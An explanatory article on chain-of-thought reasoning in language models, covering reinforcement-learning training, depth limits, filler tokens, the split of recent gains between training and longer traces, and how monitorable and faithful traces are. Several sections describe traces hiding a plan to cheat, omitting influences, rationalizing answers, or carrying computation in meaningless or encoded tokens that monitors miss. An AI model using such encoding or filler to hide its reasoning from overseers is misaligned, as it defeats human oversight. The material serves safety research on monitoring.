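# Chain-of-thought inference compute, capability gains and the transparency of model reasoning

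## How language models reason in text, and what transparency means here

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. These steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT). Since 2024, AI developers have trained models to write long traces, and a large part of the recent progress on hard problems has come from this. The extra writing requires more inference compute, which is the computation used each time someone runs the model, as opposed to the computation used to train it.

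Chain-of-thought reasoning also leaves a written trace, which is why it interests safety researchers. Most of what happens inside a language model is arithmetic on long lists of numbers. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the result as a "black box" problem, in which people see a system's output but often cannot understand the process behind it. A trace appears to offer a way to understand that process.

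### One sum, answered two ways

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from those it receives, mixing in information from earlier tokens in the text. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The model uses the last of them to compute a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. One run through the layers, which produces one new token, is called a forward pass. The software then appends the token to the text and runs the model again.

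Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a school problem to illustrate the difference a trace makes. They asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When they put a solved example before the question that gave only the answer, the model also gave only an answer, 27, which is wrong. When they rewrote the example to spell out its steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and it answered 9.

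In the first version, the model has to do any subtracting and adding in its activations before it writes the number. A reader sees only "27" and can't tell where the calculation went wrong. In the second version, the model writes "3", which becomes part of the input to every later forward pass. The model then only has to add 6 to a number already in the text, so the trace serves as a kind of working memory.

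Even here, the trace shows only the result of each step. The computation that turns "23 − 20" into "3" takes place in the model's activations and does not appear in the text.

### From a prompt to a product of training

A forward pass depends on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that its layers use. Developers set most of them in pretraining. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. A pretrained model can therefore imitate many kinds of human writing, including step-by-step arithmetic.

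The early form of chain-of-thought reasoning required no change to a model's weights. Its forerunners included the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, which the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes as intermediate computations used mainly with programs. Other groups had trained models on written solutions as far back as 2017. Wei and colleagues instead put worked examples in the prompt, using eight for most of their mathematics tests. This worked only in models with roughly 100 billion weights or more; smaller ones wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another. They also listed readability as an advantage, calling the trace "an interpretable window" into the model's behavior, but added that a full account of the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

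OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 that September, and with that model developers began to train for the trace. The method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure rewards some attempts, and the algorithm changes the weights to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published many about its own method in January 2025, and that method is simple enough to explain with the apples example.

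DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts from a pretrained model and a template that asks for reasoning first and an answer second, each between its own markers. For each question the model produces 16 attempts. Each attempt earns a reward *r* with two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for keeping to the format. The algorithm then compares every attempt with its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

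Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts at the apple problem end in 9, that a right answer is worth one point, and that all 16 keep to the format. Each right attempt then gets an *A* of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable, including the tokens of the trace. Any wording that tends to come before right answers therefore becomes more common, even though nobody has graded the reasoning.

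The first resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote longer traces with more checking and backtracking as training went on. The traces were also hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese midway. DeepSeek made the traces of its main model, DeepSeek-R1, more readable by starting with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language.

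Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to write a long trace before answering, and their traces differ in kind from prompted ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the large AI companies and several institutes, attributes this difference to what training rewards. When an ordinary chat model "thinks step by step" on request, its steps are ordinary output, which training has pushed to look helpful and harmless. When developers score only the final answer of a reasoning model, the trace isn't under that direct pressure and may contain things the answer would not, such as a plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning in effect searches for the traces that are most useful for reaching a good answer, so the text should be related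 to how the model reached its answer.

Both points hold only to the extent that developers avoid using rewards to shape the reasoning trace. DeepSeek did not avoid this entirely, because besides the language reward it used a safety reward that scored the whole response, including the reasoning.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

People who call a trace "transparent" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

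Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the words. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a language model to grade it from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout, in the language of the prompt). The grade doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a confused trace that reveals little about the final answer can still get a 4. A separate grade measures coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A complete proof written in Chinese in response to an English prompt scores low on legibility but gets full marks for coverage.

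Faithfulness is the extent to which the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a single written step to be faithful. The model's activations must encode what the step states, and that encoding must help cause the output.

A model's account of its reasoning can be legible without being faithful to the computation behind its answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. It gave that explanation after answering, but the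 same mismatch also occurs in reasoning traces. When the model had to take the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched an intermediate result that the researchers found in the activations. When it had to compute the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no sign of it. These findings need some caution because, by Anthropic's own account, the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. Nobody can yet fully check faithfulness for any model.

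Monitorability is a less demanding standard. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines it as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of the model's behavior. The monitor may be a person but is more often another language model. The paper scores monitorability by multiplying the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it correctly lets pass. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

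Monitorability therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. Guan and colleagues give the example of a monitor that cannot read French and so cannot use a faithful trace written in French. A trace can also be monitorable without being fully faithful. A later post, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. The trace omits part of the computation, but any monitor that can multiply 2 by 2 can follow it. OpenAI's researchers conclude that complete faithfulness is too strict a standard for safety work, and that what matters is whether a monitor can find what it is looking for.

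The weakness of this view is that everything depends on what the monitor is checking for. This may be what the model did (for example, whether it cheated on a programming test), which steps it took, or what influenced its answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that monitoring for influences can fail badly. They gave models a difficult diagnosis task and looked at cases that the model could practically never get right without a trace. By comparing how often the model reached the right diagnosis with and without the patient's sex in the prompt, they estimated that this information influenced at least 19% of the correct answers. The traces almost never mentioned that influence, though they might still work well for checking the rest of the medical reasoning.

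Sometimes monitoring fails because the monitor is weak. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models judge security analyses of computer code. The jury could see the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. One analysis claimed that a null character in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. This is wrong because the copying stops at the same null character. The jury accepted the analysis, but two human reviews rejected it. For one of the models under study, the jury matched the human grade in 42% of cases, less than the 53% it would have matched by always answering "correct". A better monitor might do better, as Li and colleagues say, but making the traces more faithful would not by itself have helped this jury.

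### Who gets to read the trace

All of this assumes that someone can read the trace, and ordinary users often cannot. When OpenAI released o1, it hid the raw trace and showed users a model-written summary. It gave several reasons, including competitive advantage. The reason relevant to safety was that a trace is useful for monitoring only if the company does not train it to comply with policy, and OpenAI did not want to show the public such unpolished text. In February 2025 it made the summaries for a later model, o3-mini, more detailed. *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (Mezha.Media, 2025) reports the company's explanation that a processing step removes unsafe content from the raw trace and then simplifies complicated ideas.

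A summary of this kind may well be more legible than the original but worse in the other two respects. Li and colleagues point out that summarizing can drop the hesitations and reversals a monitor would need to judge how confident the model was, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. DeepSeek-R1 avoids this problem because DeepSeek released the model itself, so anyone who runs it can read the raw text. With closed models, outsiders must rely on what the developer reports.

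There is a real case for keeping reasoning traces unpublished. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publication because public scrutiny would tempt developers to tidy up the traces. Korbak and colleagues see the same danger but take no position on publication.

### The question

If models become more capable by writing more reasoning before they answer, do people come to understand them better, and does that understanding last?

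The hopeful argument is that the added computation has to pass through text, which people and other models can read, so capability gained this way should be easier to inspect than the same capability gained another way, such as from a larger network. We can call this claim differential transparency.

The counterargument is that training also shapes the text, and can make it less like ordinary language or less faithful to the computation it appears to describe. Over time, models also come to do in their activations the reasoning they once had to write out, and activations are much harder to inspect than text.

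## Why writing out steps lets a model solve harder problems

The apple problem has only two steps, and a better model could do both in its activations. Many problems need far more steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Nearly all frontier language models use a type of network called the transformer, whose design limits how many of these steps a model can do before it writes something down.

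### Sixty layers, sixty steps

A transformer computes one activation vector per layer for each token in its input. To compute a token's layer-10 vector, it can use the layer-9 vectors of that token and all earlier tokens, but nothing from higher layers. Information therefore moves only upward through the layers, either within the same token or to later ones.

Suppose a model has 60 layers and each layer carries out one step of a calculation. A step that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so the longest possible chain of dependent steps is 60. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because the model processes the tokens in parallel and each one still passes through only 60 layers.

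Each layer can read the activations of earlier tokens only from the layer below, so a chain of steps that stays within the activations ends at layer 60, the top layer, however many tokens the model writes. The chain can continue only through a written token, which the model picks using the top layer's output and feeds into the first layer in the next forward pass. A trace of 1,000 tokens therefore allows 1,000 passes through the layers and a chain of up to 60,000 steps, plus 60 for the pass that writes the answer. The chain reaches that length only if every token depends on the one before. Korbak and colleagues rest much of their case for monitoring on this structure, because a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text at some point.

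Counting one step per layer is a simplification, since a layer does a lot of arithmetic. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a stricter count. It breaks the network into simple operations on at most two numbers each and measures depth, the longest path of such operations between one readable token and the next. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because two additions can happen at once and a third then combines their results. Adding *n* numbers has a depth of about log₂ *n*. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the paper gives an upper bound of 11,662 operations in a row, though a cleverer arrangement of the same computation might be shallower.

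Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure with slightly different rules, and give an approximation for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of each activation vector, *S* is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the result is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the length of the vectors adds 240, less than 5%, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. A trace of 1,000 tokens raises the longest possible chain about a thousandfold.

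The long path through the text also carries little information at each step. One of the example models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyze has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a single token can carry about 17 bits, while an activation vector in the same model contains 2,048 numbers.

Models have not become much deeper in recent years; developers have lengthened their reasoning traces instead. Sheffield and colleagues find no open-source reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and only slow growth in depth except in the recent Chinese model Kimi K3. For closed models, the only evidence is what the companies say. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including its 2026 flagship GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, which dates from 2023. The depth limit applies to ordinary transformers. A looped transformer avoids it by running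 the same layers several times before writing a token.

### What a longer trace adds in theory

Imagine five cups in a row, each covering a different object. Someone swaps two cups, then another two, and so on thousands of times, and asks where each object ended up. The obvious method is to keep track of the arrangement after every swap. A model with a trace can do this by writing out each new arrangement, so it only has to work out one swap at a time.

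Complexity theorists study such tasks by asking what happens as the input grows while the design of the machine stays the same. For transformers without a reasoning trace, the important class of problems is TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it at any input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates take a majority vote. Adding a long list of whole numbers is in TC⁰ because the work can be split into parts that run in parallel.

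An overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a trace inside TC⁰. The cup problem is probably outside TC⁰, because it is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, whose circuits use two-input gates and can grow in depth with the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not, though nobody has proved it.

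Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the computational power a trace adds depends heavily on its length.

| Steps in the trace, for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most what a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, and some problems beyond that |
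| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly what a computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of *n* (the class P) |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Such a machine needs 120 states to track the cups, one for each possible arrangement, so a trace about as long as the list of swaps is enough. A much shorter trace helps little, if at all. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

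Behind the table is a general relation between the number of written steps, *t*, and the running time of a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer:

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²), leaving out logarithmic factors on the right

If a Turing machine can solve a problem in *t* steps, some transformer can solve it by writing out about *t* steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can solve any problem that a transformer solves with *t* written steps in not much more than *t*² + *n*² steps, where *n* is the length of the input.

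The proof of the left-hand part shows how text can serve as memory. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer in the proof writes one token for each step, recording the state the machine entered, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get that position, then looks for the latest token that records a write there.

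These results depend on idealizations. Both parts assume that the model's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to count positions. The left-hand part also requires attention that weights the tokens it selects equally and ignores all others, a rule that no token attends to itself, and a slightly more flexible form of the usual normalization step. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) still starts from the same relation between trace length and running time, under similar assumptions.

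Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar conclusion under assumptions closer to real hardware, where numbers have a fixed number of bits and the chip rounds after every operation. Without a trace, such a transformer is even weaker and can only solve problems in AC⁰, which is like TC⁰ without the majority gates. On long enough inputs, it can't tell whether a string contains an odd or an even number of 1s. With *T* written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can. The construction handles one gate per token, and writing each token back lets the next step start again from the first layer. However, the proof allows a different network for every input length.

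Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on a version of the cup problem, composing long sequences of rearrangements of five items. Accuracy without a trace mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing one item out of five, while even shallow models did well with one. To test whether traces helped only by giving the models more information to learn from, they trained other models to produce the same partial results but never let them read those results back. These models always did worse than the ones with a real trace on the problems that theorists believe to be inherently serial, so reading the results back did help. The gap was widest in shallow networks.

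### What the theorems leave open

The theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may not find that setting. As Merrill and Sabharwal note, proving that a trace could solve a problem doesn't show that a model will learn to use one well. The limits on what a model can do without a trace hold no matter how it is trained, but they only apply to solving a problem exactly on every input, however long. A model may need no trace to get most everyday cases right using rough rules.

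A long procedure also doesn't always need many steps in a row. With the cups, you can combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while also combining 3 and 4, and so on down the list. You can then combine the results in pairs, and repeat until one rearrangement is left. Twenty-four swaps become 12 rearrangements, then 6, 3, 2 and 1, which takes five rounds instead of 24. If each layer could do one round, 60 layers would be enough for 2⁶⁰ swaps, or about a billion billion. A fixed network would still fail eventually, as the theorem requires, but only on lists too long for anyone to write.

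Actual models fail much sooner. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested 25 open models, with up to 14 billion weights, on an easier version with four labeled boxes. Every model that could do the task with a trace fell to chance level, about 4%, at four or more swaps when it had to answer at once. With a trace, the largest model, Qwen3-14B, got nearly 100% right at 24 swaps.

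The theorems can't explain a failure at four swaps. The hardness result applies only with at least five objects, since circuits of fixed depth can track any number of swaps among four objects. These models had enough layers for a shortcut that they had not learned in training. So models may become able to do much more without a trace before they reach the limit set by their depth.

Some problems probably have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, no low-depth circuit can solve this problem in general, and the researchers suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within a single forward pass. This would matter for safety if dangerous behavior requires such planning, but a result about the hardest cases doesn't show how much planning a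 particular scheme would need.

### A necessary token need not be a meaningful one

Even when a model needs its trace to solve a problem, the argument from depth shows only that some information has to pass through the tokens, not that a person could read it. The four boxes have 24 possible arrangements, and a model could record each one with an unrelated word just as well as with a label like "1:A 2:B 3:C 4:D". It would still need to write something after each swap, but only someone who knew what each word stood for could follow the trace.

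Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this gap and rely on pretraining to fill it, since a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing tends to use words in roughly their human senses. Further training can change that tendency. The depth measure of Sheffield and colleagues deliberately ignores whether a trace is meaningful. They want developers to be able to calculate the measure before training begins, so a trace that turns to gibberish during reinforcement learning still counts as a break in the chain.

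In one extreme case, meaningless tokens helped a model solve a problem. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a tiny four-layer model on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of short rows of digits, the model had to decide whether any three rows add up to zero in every position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. With 12 rows, it was right 66% of the time when it had to answer immediately, which is close to what guessing would give. It was right 100% of the time when a string of dots came between the question and the answer.

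The dots contain no information, but each one adds a column of activations. Pfau and colleagues describe a solution in which each column adds up a different pair of rows. At the next layer, each column checks whether the list contains a third row that brings its pair to zero, and the column that produces the answer then checks the others for a match. As a test, they froze most of a trained model and gave it fewer dots. Its accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original number, which suggests that the model used the columns above the dots to compute the answer.

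Filler dots let the model do more computation in parallel but add no sequential steps. The next token is a dot whatever the model has computed, so the dots carry no result back to the bottom layer, and the longest chain of computation in this model is still four layers. Formally, a transformer with filler stays inside TC⁰, even if the number of dots grows polynomially with the input length. Filler therefore suits 3SUM, where the model can check all the pairs at once, but it can't replace written-out steps for tracking a long enough sequence of cup swaps.

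Using the dots was also hard to learn. Models that trained only on dots got about 71% on lists of 14, no better than models that answered at once. The method worked when the training data also included written solutions whose steps were independent of one another. When later steps used the results of earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning, the models generally failed to use the dots. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models from 2023, did no better with filler on common question-answering and mathematics tests. Pfau and colleagues still expected larger models to learn to use filler if ordinary text contained enough suitable problems and examples.

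The finding matters for monitoring because the filler doesn't have to be dots. It could be a nonsense passage, a repetition of the question, or a sensible explanation of something else. Someone reading such a trace could miss a good deal of parallel computation in the layers above the text. Long serial computation is harder to hide completely, because the model has to carry intermediate results forward through its choice of words, even if it encodes them.

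### Computation or rationalization

A model can also write out steps that it did not need, and these can look identical to steps that it did need. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two roles that a trace can play, as Bürger and colleagues recount. The trace may be part of the computation, so that the model could not have reached its answer without it, or it may rationalize an answer that the model has already worked out in its activations.

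Xin used the boxes to test whether a model's trace carries the computation or is a rationalization. Xin replaced one arrangement in the model's own trace with a wrong one and let the model continue. The error should spread if the trace carries the computation, but the model should still give the right answer if the trace is a rationalization. In the 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen3, the error spread 97% to 100% of the time, and no model in the study returned to the correct arrangement in more than 6% of cases. The smallest Qwen3 models followed the altered step only 16% to 18% of the time, largely because they couldn't keep track of the boxes even without the change.

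This is good evidence for a narrow case. Xin chose a task the models could do only by writing out steps, gave them three worked examples in a fixed format, and turned off the long free-form reasoning that Qwen3 had learned through reinforcement learning. On ordinary questions, nobody knows the correct intermediate states so exactly, so tests of faithfulness have to be more indirect.

A trace can be incomplete even when the model needs it to reach the answer. Bürger and colleagues found almost no mention of the patient's sex in traces that were necessary for the diagnosis, so rationalization can't explain the omission.

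A trace is likely to mix the two roles. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the need to think out loud from a mere tendency to do so, and say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from each. Which problems require thinking out loud also changes as models improve. In Xin's tests with only two swaps and no trace, the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model found the right arrangement 9% of the time, and the largest 58%.

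## How much recent progress came from longer reasoning

A model can get better at hard problems by doing more computation in its activations before each token or by writing more tokens. Longer reasoning traces could have made recent progress more transparent only to the extent that the progress came from writing more tokens. Developers publish little about how much did, so outsiders have estimated the share from benchmark scores and token counts. Since November 2026, they have also had internal measurements from OpenAI.

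### What a token costs

The computation needed to write a text is roughly

compute ≈ 2 × *N* × *T*

where *N* is the number of weights (also called parameters) that the model uses for each token and *T* is the number of tokens it writes. The 2 is there because the chip does one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The rule leaves out the work of looking back at earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text, so it gives too low a figure for very long traces.

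Suppose that a model with 20 billion weights writes 10,000 tokens, and one with 200 billion weights writes 1,000:

2 × 20 billion × 10,000 = 400 trillion FLOP

2 × 200 billion × 1,000 = 400 trillion FLOP

The two answers take about the same amount of compute, but the smaller model produces ten times as much text. It does 40 billion operations between one token and the next, compared with 400 billion for the larger model, and a reader can't see any of these operations. A developer with a fixed amount of compute per answer can therefore use it on a larger model or a longer trace. The two options may not be equally accurate, though, and ten times as much text may not contain ten times as much information, since a trace can be repetitive.

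Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these models *N* counts only the weights used. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of competition mathematics problems. That works out to about 650 trillion FLOP per problem.

### Accuracy rises with the logarithm of length

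Researchers already knew from work on prompting that writing out steps can raise accuracy, and several groups had studied other ways to spend more computation on an answer. OpenAI's o1, in September 2024, showed how well this spending could pay off in a model trained to reason. In the announcement, OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, against computation on a logarithmic scale. One chart varied the amount of reinforcement learning and the other varied the computation o1 used to answer. In both, the points lie close to a straight line, which means that

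accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

Every tenfold increase in computation then adds the same number of percentage points, *b*.

OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out from the charts in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that each covers about a hundredfold range. He reads the inference-compute chart as showing accuracy rising from about 20% to about 80% over that range. That makes *b* about 30, so each doubling adds about nine points. For a model that starts with traces of 1,000 tokens, the first nine points take another 1,000 tokens, and a sixth doubling would require another 32,000. The line must also flatten eventually, because accuracy can't go above 100%.

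Accuracy and response length rose together during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025. Over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped. Some of that jump may have come from responses that the old limit would have cut off before they reached an answer.

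These results from the first generation of reasoning models do not show whether longer reasoning caused the gains. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason better and to write more at the same time, and either could have raised its score. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that DeepSeek did not control how many tokens the model spent on each problem.

A group from Stanford and the University of Washington controlled the length of reasoning in a model called s1. They shortened it by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning and prompting for the final answer, and lengthened it by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait". The added word made the model keep reasoning, and in one published example it corrected its own mistake. Accuracy rose with thinking time even though the weights stayed the same, so length has an effect of its own.

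Longer reasoning eventually stops improving accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested s1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 32 billion weights, on 60 AIME problems with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Going from 500 tokens to 2,000 raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 28.2% to 37.8%, or 3.2 points for every extra 500 tokens, and s1 gained 2.8 points per 500. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens, so raising the budget to 16,000 didn't help. Both models are small and old by now, and the peak may well come at a larger budget in newer ones.

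### One long trace or many short ones

Developers can also spend inference compute by asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. OpenAI published AIME scores for both approaches:

| Model | One attempt | Vote among 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Voting across 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score by about 4 points, while a single attempt by o1 scored 65 points higher than a single attempt by GPT-4o. The comparison isn't fair, because o1 had extra training and OpenAI did not match the compute the two models used. DeepSeek made a fairer comparison and found that voting did not close the gap to its reasoning model even when both used the same number of tokens.

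Separate attempts can't build on each other. Sixty-four traces of 1,000 tokens take about as much compute as one of 64,000, but the longest possible chain of dependent steps is only a sixty-fourth as long. Voting also fails when a model tends to make the same mistake. It usually produces the right answer if 30% of the model's answers are right and the wrong ones are scattered, but if half of the answers share one error, it produces that error, and more attempts make this more certain.

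Recognizing good answers helps much more than taking a vote. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts, but someone still has to find the successful attempt. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score to 93% by producing 1,000 attempts and ranking them with a scoring model. It also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points when OpenAI's system selected the submissions, and would have averaged 156 with random selection. With 10,000 submissions allowed, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, because the contest's own tests then identified the best submissions.

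Inference compute can increase without the reasoning getting longer. A company that reports a record score may have achieved part of it through repeated attempts, each with a trace no longer than before.

### Dividing the credit between training and length

Reasoning models are trained with more reinforcement learning than their predecessors and generate more text. Two analyses from 2025 try to separate the effects of these two changes. They use mostly the same data but reach different answers.

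*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the gain in terms of pretraining compute. Epoch fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores within a family of models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the reasoning model. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the central estimate was about ten times as much, though individual results ranged from 1 to 100 times.

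Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could measure the gains from reasoning training and longer thinking separately. It found that the two were roughly equal. These gains multiply, so if together they are worth a tenfold increase in pretraining, each is worth about a threefold increase.

Epoch AI acknowledges that even with extended thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Some of the gain credited to training therefore came from longer output.

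In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord separated the gains from training from the gains from longer reasoning. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy against the logarithm of its token count, drew a line through the points, and measured how far the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below that line at its own, much shorter, length. That gap is the improvement from training at a fixed length, and the rest of the improvement came from longer traces.

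| Benchmark | Gain at the old length | Gain from writing more | Share from writing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (high-school competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest traces were about 30 times as long as the older model's. The Mock AIME figure depends heavily on the assumption that the line is straight, when it probably curves. Ord finds that writing more still accounts for most of the gain if the line is curved.

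Both analyses assume that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic improved the model in other ways too, Ord's figures for training are too high, which would strengthen his conclusion. His split also covers only one pair of models from one company, on three benchmarks that suit reasoning models well, which is a larger limitation. In Epoch AI's wider collection, about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Reasoning helped little with creative writing or with guessing where a photo was taken.

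The credit also can't be divided cleanly between training and length, because the split depends on which is added first. Ord adds training first and length second. If we instead gave the older model 30 times as many tokens before training it, and it gained nothing from them, all 34 points on MATH would be credited to training, because training taught the model to use the extra tokens. Ord grants that reinforcement learning makes long traces productive. The training can be quite modest, and s1 needed only about seven GPU-hours. But the researchers trained s1 on traces from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models, so most of the learning had already happened when Google trained that model.

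Ord's order is the more useful one for the question of transparency because it shows how much of the improvement disappears when the trained model writes no more than its predecessor did. On these benchmarks, most of the improvement disappears.

### Whether the gains stay in the trace

That result describes the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. In his second essay, Ord uses the other o1 chart to examine what happens when developers keep adding reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in this training raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%, half the slope of the chart for inference compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, but only 100 times as much inference compute. Later models fit the pattern. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed roughly three times as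 many tokens to match o3.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still good value while it made up a tiny part of the cost of training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase might raise the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once developers spend as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that the company's Grok 4 had already reached that point. In October 2025 Ord therefore expected longer reasoning traces to be the main way left to turn more computation into better results.

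In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make productive use of longer outputs, and sees little sign that it packs more reasoning steps into a single forward pass. But Epoch considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, since Ord had to read slopes from a few points on unlabeled axes. A better training method can also change the slope. In a study at much smaller scale, one method had a slope more than twice that of the method DeepSeek used.

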